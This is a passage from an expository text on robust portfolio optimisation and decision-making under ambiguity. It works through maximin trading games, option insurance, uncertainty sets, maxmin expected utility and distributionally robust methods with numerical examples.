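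Stop orders can weaken the guarantee even inside her ranges. The SEC warns that a brief dip during the day can trigger one. Suppose security 1 falls to 75 at noon and recovers to 110 by *t* + 1. Her forecast was right and her shares would have been worth 16,500, but the stop order sold them at noon for about 11,250. The guarantee of 13,500 depends on her having at least 15,000 whenever she is right, and she may have less if a stop order can sell her shares early.

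### Paying for a floor

A put option does what the stop order was meant to do, because its owner can sell at the strike price however low the market price is. But the trader has to pay for the put. If a put on security 1 with a strike of 100 costs 4 dollars, she can buy 96 shares and 96 puts for 9,984 dollars without borrowing, and keep 16 dollars in cash.

| Price of security 1 at *t* + 1 | 100 shares | 96 shares with 96 puts | Cash |
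|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 11,500 | 11,056 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,616 | 10,000 |
| 75 | 7,500 | 9,616 | 10,000 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 9,616 | 10,000 |

Her floor of 9,616 depends only on the seller of the puts paying what is owed, not on any forecast or price range. She could also buy call options on security 2, which would limit the cost of buying back the shares she borrowed. She cannot see the benefit of the puts or the calls in Belenky and Egorova's game, because they leave the limit on the buyer's loss out of its payoff.

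Zymler, Rustem and Kuhn (2009), in *Robust Portfolio Optimization with Derivative Insurance Guarantees*, build this kind of insurance into a maximin portfolio and distinguish between a weak and a strong guarantee. Under a weak guarantee, the portfolio's return never falls below the calculated worst case as long as all asset returns stay within the uncertainty set. A strong guarantee holds for every possible asset return, including those in a crash. The 13,500 does not meet even the weak standard, because the shares can be worth 11,250 while both prices are inside their ranges. The 11,250 meets it for the shares alone, and the 4,750 meets it for the whole trade.

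An investor could also try to protect herself against crashes by making the uncertainty set large enough to include them, but Zymler and colleagues object that the portfolio may then be so cautious that it does badly in normal times. In their model, she keeps the set to a reasonable size and buys options to insure against whatever lies outside it. She chooses how much of the worst-case return the insurance must preserve and pays for that protection through the option premiums. Option payouts do not change in proportion to share prices, which complicates the calculation, but the problem is still convex, so computers can solve it efficiently for many stocks and options.

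They tested the model on simulated prices, some with sudden drops, and on real market data. They report that in the real data, the insured portfolios did better than both uninsured maximin and mean-variance portfolios. This is encouraging, but the result depends on how many crashes the test period contained and what options cost at the time. The version published later, *Robust portfolio optimization with derivative insurance guarantees* (2011), describes the method as a trade-off between the two guarantees.

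Whatever options the trader chooses, the floor under the strong guarantee cannot be higher than what the same money would bring if kept in cash. If some combination of shares and options were certain to end up worth more, anyone could make a riskless profit by buying it with borrowed money, and traders would soon bid up its price. A trader who wants the highest possible floor under all circumstances will therefore keep her cash, while one who buys insured shares accepts a slightly lower floor in return for a chance of gain.

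### An opponent who is not there

Many people's first objection to the maximin approach is that the market is not trying to make a small trader lose, so planning as if it were seems paranoid.

Nature is only a device for computing a bound. If the price of a share is between 75 and 115, then 150 shares are worth at least 11,250, whether the price depends on an enemy, on chance or on the weather. Belenky and Egorova take this view too, and put the words "to choose" in quotation marks when they say that the stock exchange chooses prices. Nature is also less hostile in their model than the word "game" suggests. A real enemy would make the trader's forecasts fail every time, but the model requires her forecasts for security 1 to be right in 60% of cases.

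This answer defends the bound, but not the advice to choose the portfolio with the highest bound. Luce and Raiffa pointed out that caution loses its usual justification when the opponent has no interest in the outcome, so the trader needs another reason to care so much about the worst case. She might accept Milnor's axioms, or she might dislike ambiguity, as half of the US respondents did.

She might also owe 9,500 dollars at *t* + 1 and have no other money. She then cannot risk buying 100 shares without insurance, because a price below 95 would leave her short, even if the market usually does well. But she does not need the highest floor either. The 96 shares with puts leave her at least 9,616 dollars, which covers the debt, and they bring her a profit if the price ends above about 104. The maximin choice is still to keep all her money in cash.

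## Choosing the set of prices open to nature

Belenky and Egorova let the trader use any polyhedra to describe the prices open to nature, but they give her little advice on which to choose. The choice matters, since one extra belief about how far security 2 would fall was enough to make a short sale worthwhile. Researchers in robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must work for all data in a given set, have worked out how sets of different shapes behave.

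To compare the shapes, suppose a trader divides her money between two shares and cash. She forecasts that a dollar in share A will become $1.10, but it may fall short by up to $0.15. A dollar in share B should become $1.08, with a shortfall of up to $0.12. A dollar in cash stays a dollar. For each asset *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the fraction of her money in it, *r*ᵢ its forecast return per dollar and *d*ᵢ its largest shortfall.

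### A separate range for each asset

The simplest set gives every asset its own range, as in Belenky and Egorova's two-security example, so the trader's worst return is

Σ *x*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ).

Allen Soyster treated uncertain linear programmes in much this way in 1973. The planner replaces each uncertain number by its worst value and solves an ordinary linear programme of the same size. If the trader can also sell short, nature puts the assets she has shorted at the top of their ranges. The worst return becomes Σ (*r*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ|), and maximising it is still a linear programme.

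The same shortcut works whenever one move by nature is worst for every portfolio. *Robust Bond Portfolio Construction via Convex-Concave Saddle Point Optimization* (2022) gives the example of bonds, which lose value when any interest rate rises. If the set contains a point where every rate is at its highest, that point is the worst case and no search is needed.

The trader needs only two numbers per asset, which she could take from the best and worst months of the past ten years or from her own judgement. But, as in Belenky and Egorova's example, she then has no reason to diversify. The worst values here are 0.95 for A, 0.96 for B and 1 for cash, so she puts everything into cash, or into B if she cannot hold cash.

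### A budget for shortfalls

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim thought that Soyster's method gave up too much return for its protection. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), they kept the ranges but limited how many assets can go wrong together. The limit is a number *G*, which they write as the Greek letter gamma. Nature gives each asset a fraction *z*ᵢ of its largest shortfall, between 0 and 1, and the fractions may add up to at most *G*. The worst return is

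Σ *r*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − max over *z* of Σ *d*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*z*ᵢ.

When *G* is a whole number, nature picks the *G* assets with the largest products *d*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The linked airlines from earlier are an example with a budget of 1.6, since each could fall by 25 dollars but their total could fall by only 40.

By the duality step used for Belenky and Egorova's game, the trader's problem is again a linear programme. It has one new variable *θ* for the budget and one new variable *q*ᵢ for each asset:

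maximise Σ *r*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *Gθ* − Σ *q*ᵢ, subject to *θ* + *q*ᵢ ≥ *d*ᵢ*x*ᵢ for every asset, Σ *x*ᵢ = 1, and no variable below zero.

With *G* = 0, nothing can go wrong, and the trader puts all her money into A. With *G* = 1, nature can ruin one share completely or both partly. If the trader puts a fraction *a* into A and *b* into B, nature's best move costs her the larger of 0.15*a* and 0.12*b*. Moving money out of the share that nature attacks reduces the damage until the two are equal:

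0.15*a* = 0.12*b* and *a* + *b* = 1, so *a* = 4/9 and *b* = 5/9.

Nature can now take 0.0667 from either share. The forecast return is 1.0889, so the guaranteed result is 1.0222, which is better than cash.

| *G* | Share A | Share B | Cash | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.085 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 1.0222 |
| 1.2 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 1.0089 |
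| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For larger budgets, the same split guarantees 1.0889 − 0.0667*G*. The guarantee falls to 1 at *G* = 4/3, and above that the trader keeps everything in cash. With *G* = 2, nature can push both shares to their worst prices at once, which is the same as giving each share its own range.

The trader diversifies only when *G* is between 2/15 and 4/3. Below 2/15, A's higher forecast outweighs the small losses nature can cause. Above 4/3, nature can lower both share prices so much that splitting the money no longer helps.

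### The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim tested their method on 150 invented shares. The forecast return rises in equal steps from just above 1.15 for share 1 to 1.20 for share 150, and the largest deviation from the forecast rises with it, from 0.024 to 0.290. The returns are independent, and each is distributed symmetrically around its forecast.

| *G* | Shares held | Forecast return | Guaranteed result | Bound on the chance of ending below it |
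|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 | 53% |
| 5 | about 88 | 1.184 | 1.171 | 37% |
| 10 | about 120 | 1.178 | 1.160 | 23% |
| 20 | 150 | 1.168 | 1.147 | 6% |
| 40 | 150 | 1.168 | 1.127 | 0.07% |
| 45 | 1 | 1.150 | 1.127 | 0.02% |

When the budget *G* is 0, the investor buys only share 150, which could return as little as 0.91. As *G* rises she adds safer shares, and once it reaches about 17 she holds all 150, with the amount in each inversely proportional to its possible deviation. Her portfolio then stays the same until *G* passes 40, when she switches everything to share 1. This is Soyster's solution, because share 1 has the highest worst-case return of the 150. Raising *G* from 0 to 20 lowers her forecast return by 3.2 cents per dollar, a loss called the "price of robustness".

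The last column comes from a theorem. If *n* returns vary independently and symmetrically within their ranges, the chance that the portfolio ends below its guaranteed result is at most about

1 − Φ((*G* − 1)/√*n*),

where Φ(*s*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *s*. For *n* = 150 and *G* = 20, this is 1 − Φ(1.55), or 6%. To keep the chance below 1%, the investor needs a *G* of about 1 + 2.33√*n*, which is 24 for 100 shares and 105 for 2,000. The larger her portfolio, the smaller the fraction of shares she has to protect against.

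Bertsimas and Sim also simulated 10,000 outcomes, with each return at the top or the bottom of its range, and the simulated frequencies were close to the bound. In a typical simulated outcome, about 75 shares end at the bottom, far more than the 20 that the budget allows. The guarantee usually holds anyway because the rest end at the top and make up for them. The budget thus sets a safety margin, and the investor need not believe that at most 20 shares will do badly.

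This depends on independence, which is a poor assumption for shares. Suppose the 150 shares belong to 15 industries of ten, and the ten shares in an industry always move together. With *G* = 20, the portfolio of all 150 shares then ends below 1.147 about 30% of the time instead of 6%. If all 150 fell to the bottom of their ranges at once, the portfolio would return 1.014. Belenky and Egorova assume that whole groups of securities move in the same direction, so a trader who shares their view cannot rely on the theorem. She could treat each industry as one asset with its own range, but with *n* = 15 she would need a *G* of about 10 for the same 1% chance.

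Cai, Teo and colleagues (2000), in *Portfolio Optimization Under a Minimax Rule*, derived a similar rule from a different starting point. Their investor measures a portfolio's risk by its riskiest holding, where a holding's risk is the amount invested times the asset's average absolute deviation. This measure has the same form as the penalty with *G* = 1, so she also holds shares in inverse proportion to their riskiness. Cai and colleagues found an explicit formula for the best portfolio at every level of caution. They call the rule very conservative, and the formula does not use the covariances between assets. It would therefore treat two airlines the same as an airline and an oil producer, although the second pair is more likely to offset each other's losses.

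### An ellipsoid

A budget is a polyhedron, so nature's worst move is at a corner. An ellipsoid has no corners. For shares A and B, it is the set of shortfalls *u* with

(*u*ₐ/0.15)² + (*u*ᵦ/0.12)² ≤ *k*²,

where the radius *k* controls the size. With *k* = 1, either share alone can suffer its full shortfall, or both can suffer 71% of theirs, but both cannot suffer it in full. For any number of assets, write *S* for the matrix that gives the ellipsoid its shape. The worst return is then

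Σ *r*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *k*√⟨*x*, *Sx*⟩.

The square root makes the trader's problem a conic quadratic programme, which is harder to solve than a linear one but still convex. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that an uncertain linear programme with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set always leads to a problem of this type, which computers can solve efficiently.

In the example, the trader puts everything into A as long as *k* is at most 2/15, the same threshold as for the budget. Above 2/15 she moves money into B gradually, whereas with a budget she switches straight to 4/9 in A and 5/9 in B. At *k* = 0.5 she holds about 49% in A and 51% in B, with a guaranteed result of 1.042. Her holdings approach the 4/9 and 5/9 split as *k* nears 0.94, and above 0.94 she keeps cash.

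A trader could use the covariance matrix of the returns as *S*. The quantity under the square root is then the portfolio's variance, so she maximises the forecast return minus *k* standard deviations. Any portfolio she chooses this way is one that a mean-variance investor might also choose. However, this ellipsoid requires covariance estimates, which she may have doubted she could make.

The ellipsoid is more useful when it describes errors in the estimates. In *Robust Portfolio Selection Problems* (2003), Donald Goldfarb and Garud Iyengar suppose that a few factors, such as the market as a whole, drive all the returns. Each share has an average return, a sensitivity to every factor and some noise. Regression gives estimates of these numbers and a confidence region around each estimate, and Goldfarb and Iyengar let nature choose from these regions. With 100 shares and three factors, the investor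 needs about 500 estimates and bounds on their errors, while the standard mean-variance calculation needs 5,150 estimates. *First-Order Methods for Solving Convex (Strongly) Concave Minimax Problems with Functional Constraints* (2026) restates a problem of this kind, in which the investor maximises the worst average return while keeping the worst variance below a fixed level.

### A list of past returns

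An investor can avoid estimating anything by letting nature repeat the past. Young (1998), in *A Minimax Portfolio Selection Rule with Linear Programming Solution*, chooses the portfolio whose worst past period was best, among those whose average return reaches a target. Write *r*ₜⱼ for the return on share *j* in month *t*. The worst return is the smallest of the sums Σ *r*ₜⱼ*x*ⱼ, one sum for each month, and the rule is

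maximise *v*, subject to *v* ≤ Σ *r*ₜⱼ*x*ⱼ for every month *t*, Σ *x*ⱼ = 1, an average return of at least the target, and *x* ≥ 0.

The programme needs only one extra variable, *v*, and one constraint per past period (Mansini, Ogryczak and Speranza, 2014, *Twenty years of linear programming based portfolio optimization*). Young also notes that investors can add whole-number conditions, for example to include fixed transaction charges. *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance* (2026) gives a variant without a target, which maximises the sum of the worst and average returns.

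Young found that his portfolios were diversified and, for normally distributed returns, nearly the same as mean-variance portfolios. The worst of 60 normal monthly returns is typically about 2.3 standard deviations below the average, so maximising the worst month is roughly the same as maximising the average minus 2.3 standard deviations, which a mean-variance investor might also do. Young argued that his rule is more sensible in one respect, because a mean-variance investor can prefer less money to more. For example, such an investor may prefer a certain gain of 1%, which has no variance, to an equal chance of 3% and 5%.

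Maximin portfolios may no longer resemble mean-variance portfolios when there is little data. *Optimal Portfolios using Linear Programming Models* (2002) compared the two methods on five securities over twelve months. The maximin portfolio had the highest return and risk, and the minimum-variance portfolio had the lowest of both.

### How a few months decide the answer

Suppose an investor has 60 months of data on two shares. In one month the first share gained 10% and the second lost 2%. In another the first lost 8% and the second gained 6%. Both gained at least 2% in each of the other 58 months. If she puts a fraction *a* of her money into the first share and the rest into the second, her returns in those two months are −2 + 12*a* and 6 − 14*a* per cent. Her worst monthly return is highest at *a* = 0.31, where she gains 1.7% in both. Had the first share lost 26% instead of 8%, she would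 put only 18% of her money into it. But doubling its gains in the other 58 months would not change her portfolio, unless her target for the average return affected it.

The number of months that determine her portfolio usually equals the number of shares in it. Arnaut-Berilo, Zaimović and Šikalo (2017), in *Efficiency of the minmax portfolio on the European capital market*, applied a version of the rule without a target to 48 large European companies, using the 60 months from 2004 to 2008. They set it up as a matrix game in which the investor picks shares and the market picks a past month. The solution held nine shares, none above 20% of the portfolio, so about nine of the 60 months determined it. In the worst month, the portfolio lost an average of 0.069% a day, or about 1.5% over the month. They acknowledge that the rule is sensitive to extreme past returns.

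Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005), in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, measured how much risk sampling error adds to a portfolio. They generated returns for *N* independent shares over *T* periods, chose a portfolio from that sample, and compared its true standard deviation with that of the best possible portfolio. When the investor minimises variance, the ratio is about 1/√(1 − *N*/*T*), so with a third as many shares as periods her portfolio is about 22% riskier than necessary. The errors were much larger under Young's rule, which uses only the worst observations. They grow without limit as *N* approaches half of *T*, whereas with variance this happens only when *N* approaches *T*.

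Kondor and colleagues also allowed unlimited short sales, and in that case Young's rule may have no solution at all. If some portfolio beat another in every past period, the investor can sell the worse one short, buy the better one with the proceeds and repeat this forever, apparently at no risk. The chance that a solution exists is

(1/2ᵀ⁻¹) × the sum of the binomial coefficients C(*T* − 1, *k*) for *k* from *N* − 1 to *T* − 1.

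The probability that some portfolio minimises the worst loss in the sample is 89% for five shares and twelve months, about 60% for 30 shares and 60 months, and only 3% for ten shares and twelve months. *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (2008) proves that the rule has no solution exactly when one portfolio dominates another in the sample.

A ban on short sales guarantees a solution, but Kondor and colleagues argue that it hides the instability without removing it. The solution is usually at a corner of a polyhedron, and a slightly different sample can make it jump to another corner. An investor could also maximise the average return over, say, the worst 10% of months instead of the return in the single worst month, which is still a linear programme. This uses more of the data, but Kondor and colleagues were surprised to find that it takes an even longer history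 to guarantee a solution when short sales are unlimited.

### Where the size of the set comes from

A trader adopts maximin because she cannot give probabilities, but she seems to need them to choose *G* or *k*. Bertsimas and Sim's investor picks *G* by deciding how small a chance of failure she wants. An investor can choose Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's radius *k* in the same way, because for independent and symmetric shortfalls the chance of ending below the guaranteed result is at most exp(−*k*²/2), a bound of 1% at *k* = 3.03. *Robust Optimization*, the field's standard textbook, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, places its section on how to specify an uncertainty set at the start of the chapter on constraints that must hold with a given probability.

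The usual reply is that the trader can describe a set with much less information than a distribution. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) assumes only that the data belong to the set. For 100 shares, separate ranges need 200 numbers and a budget needs 201, compared with 5,150 for mean-variance theory. The theorem on *G* holds for every symmetric distribution within the ranges, so she does not have to choose one. This reply defends ranges and budgets well, but it is weak for an ellipsoid based on the covariances of returns, which needs 5,151 numbers. It also covers only what she has to estimate, and she must still assume that shares move independently, which is a strong claim about probabilities and often false.

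A trader could instead choose *G* without using probabilities, according to how much trouble she wants to withstand. A fund that must survive any two of its ten holdings failing together can set *G* = 2 without estimating how likely that is. The guarantee then covers only the outcomes in the set, and she does not know how often it will fail. The set must also keep the problem solvable, and *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025) describes the modeller's task as finding a realistic set that does so.

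Past returns can also limit the probability that the guarantee fails, without assuming a distribution. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi showed how in *Uncertain convex programs* (2005), and their argument applies to Young's rule without a target. If we add next month to the *T* months in the list and solve the programme again, next month can be worse than the old guaranteed result only if it is one of the months that determine the new solution. With *n* shares, at most *n* months do. If next month is drawn in the same way as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the *T* + 1, so the chance that it breaks the guarantee is at most *n*/(*T* + 1).

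With two shares and 60 months, that is 3.3%. With the 48 European companies it is 79%, which is too high to be useful. Since only about nine months determined that portfolio, a fairer estimate is 9/61, or 15%. An investor can therefore expect a month worse than the supposed maximum loss about once in seven months, even if the market does not change. Arnaut-Berilo and colleagues say that the maximum holds only if the past represents the future well, but it can fail even then, because the portfolio was chosen to do well in those 60 months.

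Newer methods learn the set from data and check it on separate data, which avoids this bias. In *Learning-Based Robust Optimization* (2021), Hong, Huang and Lam split the observations into two parts. They use one part to find a shape, such as an ellipsoid that fits the returns closely, and then enlarge it until it contains enough of the other part. If the set contains all of 59 fresh observations, the trader can be 95% confident that it will contain at least 95% of future returns, because a set that covered less would pass this test less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049). To cover 99% of returns with the same confidence, she needs 299 observations, or about 25 years of monthly data. The method works for any distribution, but the observations must be independent and the distribution must not change.

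The resulting set is often larger than the trader needs. She only wants her own portfolio to stay above its guaranteed result, which can happen even when returns fall outside the set, as in Bertsimas and Sim's simulations.

The set can change with market conditions. In *Data-Driven Conditional Robust Optimization* (2022), Chenreddy, Bandi and Delage group past observations by conditions such as recent volatility and learn a separate set for each group. A trader can then use a small set in calm markets and a large one in turbulent ones, so she does not have to plan for a crash every month. But this leaves less data for each set. If she divides 299 months equally among five groups, each has about 60. That is just enough for the 95% test and far too few for the 99% one, even before she sets any aside to learn the shapes of the sets.

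## When nature chooses a probability distribution

When nature can choose any price in a range, a price at the edge counts as much as one in the middle. A trader who has watched a share for years usually knows more than the range, even if she can't write down the share's full distribution. She may know that her forecasts come true 60% of the time, or that future returns will probably be distributed roughly like past ones. She can use this knowledge by letting nature choose a probability distribution instead of a price, from a set of distributions she considers possible. Economists call these distributions her priors. She buys the portfolio whose lowest average result across these distributions is highest.

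### Maxmin expected utility

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler identified the conditions a person's preferences must meet for her to choose in this way. Their gambles give a prize in every state of nature, and the prize may itself be a lottery with known odds. Four of the six conditions are routine: she can rank all gambles without cycles, her ranking is continuous, a gamble with a better prize in every state ranks at least as high, and she is not indifferent between everything. The other two are uncertainty aversion and certainty independence.

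Uncertainty aversion means that a trader who is indifferent between two gambles likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. Milnor's convexity axiom is the same condition for half-and-half mixtures. Mixing can only help her hedge, as it did with the two opposite shares.

Certainty independence means that mixing two gambles with the same sure prize, in the same proportions, does not change how she ranks them. Ordinary expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any third gamble, and Ellsberg's subjects violate that requirement. Most of them prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether they keep their bet or swap it for a bet on yellow. The bet on black then wins with a known chance of one in three, however many of the 60 balls are black. The bet on red wins with a chance anywhere between one in six and one in two. Someone who likes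 known odds would then prefer the bet on black. Certainty independence allows this reversal because a bet on yellow is not a sure prize.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person meets these conditions exactly when she has a utility function *u* and a closed, convex set *C* of distributions, and values each gamble *f* at

min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*f*)],

where E_P is the average under the distribution *P*. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Her preferences determine *C* completely, and they determine *u* except for its unit and zero point.

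The proof uses certainty independence to show that the value of a gamble grows in proportion to its size and rises one for one with a sure gain, both measured in utility. Uncertainty aversion implies that two gambles held together are worth at least as much as the sum of their separate values. Any function with these properties equals the lowest of a family of averages, just as a dome is the lower edge of all the flat planes that touch it from above.

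The rule explains the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn experiment. Suppose a person thinks that between 20 and 40 of the 90 balls are black, and values money in proportion to its amount. A $100 bet on red is worth $33 to her, and the same bet on black is worth $22 at worst. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth $67, and one on "red or yellow" is worth $56 at worst. She therefore prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which are the popular choices. The rule reduces to expected utility if *C* contains only one distribution, and to Wald's maximin if *C* contains every distribution.

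### The trader's game as a special case

Belenky and Egorova maximise the maxmin expected utility of a trader with linear utility, who values every extra dollar equally. Her priors are all the distributions under which each forecast is right with its stated probability and prices stay inside the stated polyhedra.

To prove this, take the group she expects to rise and any one of her priors. When she is right, her shares in the group are worth at least min ⟨*x*⁺, *y*⁺⟩, and when she is wrong, at least min ⟨*x*⁺, *z*⁺⟩. Their average value under that prior is therefore at least

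*p*⁺ × min ⟨*x*⁺, *y*⁺⟩ + (1 − *p*⁺) × min ⟨*x*⁺, *z*⁺⟩.

The average equals this number under one of her priors, which sets the worst prices permitted after a correct forecast when she is right and the worst permitted after a wrong forecast when she is wrong. The same argument applies to the other two groups. A single prior can do this for all three groups at once, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the lowest average over her priors is the payoff in Belenky and Egorova's game. Her set of priors is also convex, because mixing two of them changes neither the forecast probabilities nor the permitted prices.

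For security 1, each prior puts a probability of 0.6 on prices from 100 to 115 and 0.4 on prices from 75 to 100. The average price can therefore be anything from 90 to 109, the no-trade interval found earlier. The worst prior for 150 shares puts 0.6 on a price of 100 and 0.4 on a price of 75. The average result under this prior is the guaranteed result of 13,500 dollars.

The trader can therefore defend her rule with Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. However, the axioms allow any utility function, while Belenky and Egorova's payoff requires a linear one, which is why she preferred a 40% chance of ending with 90 to a certain 110. If doubling a loss made it more than twice as bad for her, she could no longer add the six minimums, because a loss in one group would be worse for her when the others had also lost. It would then matter whether her forecasts tend to fail together, which her priors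 leave nature to choose, and the problem would no longer be a linear programme.

### Distributions close to the data

An investor can start from a record of past returns instead of forecasts. The portfolio with the highest average return in her sample usually did best partly by luck, so it tends to earn less afterwards. In distributionally robust optimisation, she guards against this by choosing the portfolio with the highest worst-case average return over all distributions close to her sample.

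Delage and Ye (2010) define closeness by moments, meaning averages and covariances. Their set contains every distribution whose average lies in an ellipsoid around the sample average and whose covariances are not too large compared with the sample's. With linear utility only the average matters, so this set gives the same worst case as an ellipsoid of average returns. The limit on covariances matters when the investor also cares about the chance of a large loss.

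Suppose a share has an average gain of 10 and a standard deviation of 20. If gains follow a normal distribution, the chance that the share ends at least 30 below its average is about 7%. Over all distributions with this average and standard deviation, the chance can be as high as

20² / (20² + 30²) = 31%.

Nature reaches 31% with a share that has only two possible results, 30 below the average or 13.3 above it, and no real share behaves like this. *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* (Shyamalkumar and Wang, 2026) repeats an objection from earlier work that moment sets tend to include implausible distributions and so make investors too cautious.

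The other common approach uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. With 60 months of data, each month has a probability of 1/60. Nature may change the returns of any month, provided the average size of its changes is at most a radius *ε*. The set of distributions it can reach is called a Wasserstein ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) showed that the best portfolio against such a ball can often be found with a linear programme. Researchers also use measures such as relative entropy, which compare the probabilities of the same outcomes under two distributions. When the allowed distributions are those close to a sample by one of these measures, nature can make bad months more likely but cannot add a month worse than any on record.

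For the average return, the worst case over a Wasserstein ball has a simple formula. Write *m* for the list of the shares' average returns in the sample and *x* for the portfolio weights. If nature changes one month's returns by a list *d*, the portfolio's return in that month changes by ⟨*x*, *d*⟩. Let ‖*d*‖ be the size of the change, and let ‖*x*‖\* be the largest value that ⟨*x*, *d*⟩ can take when ‖*d*‖ is 1. (Mathematicians call the second the dual norm of the first.) Then

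⟨*x*, *d*⟩ ≥ −‖*x*‖\* × ‖*d*‖.

The average size of nature's changes is at most *ε*, so the average return falls by at most *ε*‖*x*‖\*. Nature can cause a fall of exactly this amount by making the same change, the most harmful one of size *ε*, in every month. Therefore

worst average return = ⟨*x*, *m*⟩ − *ε*‖*x*‖\*.

### When equal weights are best

The penalty depends on how one measures the size of a change. If it is the sum of the absolute changes in the individual returns, then ‖*x*‖\* is the largest portfolio weight, because nature reduces the portfolio's return most by applying the whole allowed change to the largest holding.

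Take shares A and B from the last section, and suppose that in the sample a dollar in them became $1.10 and $1.08 on average. If the investor puts a fraction *a* of at least one half into A and the rest into B, her worst average return is

1.10*a* + 1.08(1 − *a*) − *εa* = 1.08 + *a*(0.02 − *ε*).

If the radius is below 0.02, the difference in means, she puts everything into A. If it is above 0.02, the result falls as *a* rises, so she lowers *a* to one half and holds A and B equally. She goes no lower, because B would then be the larger holding and nature would target it instead.

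With more shares to choose from, she holds equal amounts of the few with the highest averages. She adds the next share when the radius exceeds the sum of the gaps between its average and the averages of the shares she already holds. A share C with an average of 1.05 is 0.05 behind A and 0.03 behind B, so she adds it when the radius passes 0.08.

| Radius | Portfolio | Sample average | Worst average |
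|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | all in A | 1.100 | 1.090 |
| 0.05 | half each in A and B | 1.090 | 1.065 |
| 0.10 | a third each in A, B and C | 1.077 | 1.043 |

Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012) proved a general version in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*. Their investor minimises the worst-case risk of her portfolio over a Wasserstein ball, for any of a broad class of risk measures. As the radius grows, her best portfolio approaches equal weights. The penalty on the norm of the weights grows with the radius, while the part of the risk that comes from the sample stays the same. The penalty eventually dominates, and equal weights minimise the norm.

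In *Distributionally Robust Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Wasserstein Distances*, Blanchet, Chen and Zhou (2022) show how this works for variance. When changes are measured by ordinary straight-line distance, the worst standard deviation is the sample's plus a penalty of *ε* times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If *ε* is 5 percentage points, the penalty is 5 points for a portfolio of one stock and 1 point for a portfolio split equally among 25. They also give a method for choosing the radius from the data.

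Shyamalkumar and Wang use a Wasserstein ball for only part of the distribution. Their investor trusts her model of normal markets but has little data on crises. Nature chooses the distribution of returns in a crisis from a ball, and can also slightly vary the chance of a crisis. They illustrate that chance with three crashes in 40 years, or 7.5% a year. A single ball around the whole distribution would have to be larger, and would contain distributions that look nothing like a mixture of normal years and crises. Even in their model, the portfolio approaches equal weights as the ball around the crisis distribution grows.

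The theorem gives a reason for equal weighting that does not depend on its record in market data, but it assumes that nature can change every share's returns equally easily. If A's returns were easier to change than B's, the investor would hold less of A, as she did when nature had a budget of one and she put 4/9 into A and 5/9 into B. If she could also hold cash, and nature could not change its return, she would move from equal thirds in A, B and C to cash once the radius passed 0.23, the sum of the three shares' excess returns over cash.

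The investor's choice also depends on how the size of a change is measured. If it is measured by the largest change in any single return, nature can lower every return by *ε* at once. The penalty is then *ε* for every portfolio without short sales, so the investor puts everything into A, however large the radius.

### Milder rules

Maxmin expected utility uses only the worst prior. The alpha-maxmin rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utility over the priors, so it is Hurwicz's rule with distributions in place of outcomes. If the weight on the best prior is *a*, a share of security 1 is worth 90 + 19*a* to the trader when she buys it, and she expects to pay 109 − 19*a* to buy it back when she sells it short. At today's price of 100, she stays out as long as *a* is below 9/19, or 0.47. If *a* is above 10/19, both buying and selling short look profitable to her,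 which is hard to defend.

Chen and Xu (2026), in *α-robust utility maximization with intractable claims*, apply this rule to an investor who will receive money from outside the market, such as an inheritance. She knows the distribution of this money but not how it relates to her investments. Suppose her portfolio will be worth 90 or 130 and the inheritance 0 or 20, with equal chances. In the worst case, both are low or both are high, which leaves her with 90 or 150. In the best case, one is high when the other is low, which leaves her with 110 or 130. Her average is 120 either way, so the relationship matters only if she dislikes risk. Chen and Xu show that for a family of utility functions she needs only the two separate distributions, which turns a hard trading problem into a choice among distributions of final wealth.

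Another rule lets nature choose any distribution but charges it for moving away from a reference distribution *P*. The investor maximises

min over *Q* of { E_Q[*u*] + *β* × D(*Q*‖*P*) },

where D measures how far *Q* is from *P* and *β* sets the charge. For the single share that gains 30 or loses 10, let the reference probability of a rise be one half and let D be relative entropy. If the investor puts a fraction *f* of her money into the share, nature lowers the probability of a rise to 1/(1 + e^(40*f*/*β*)). She keeps investing until that probability reaches one quarter, where the share's average gain is zero, so

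*f* = *β* × ln 3 / 40.

With *β* = 20 she invests 55% of her money, with *β* = 10 she invests 27%, and with *β* above 36.4 she invests everything. Under Wald's rule she invested nothing in the same share. A drawback of the formula is that an observer cannot tell from her choices whether she doubts the probabilities or dislikes risk, because an investor who fully trusts the reference probabilities and has the utility function −e^(−gain/*β*) would make the same choices.

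The smooth ambiguity rule averages over the possible models instead of using only the worst one. The investor gives each model a probability, works out her expected utility under each, and averages the results using a function that gives extra weight to low values. Suppose she thinks the share's chance of rising is either 1/4 or 3/4, and that the two are equally likely. If she invests everything, her average gain is 0 under the first model and 20 under the second. A plain average of these is 10. If she applies −e^(−*v*/10) to each value *v*, averages, and then applies the inverse function, she gets 5.7. The more sharply the function curves, the closer the result gets to the worst value, 0.

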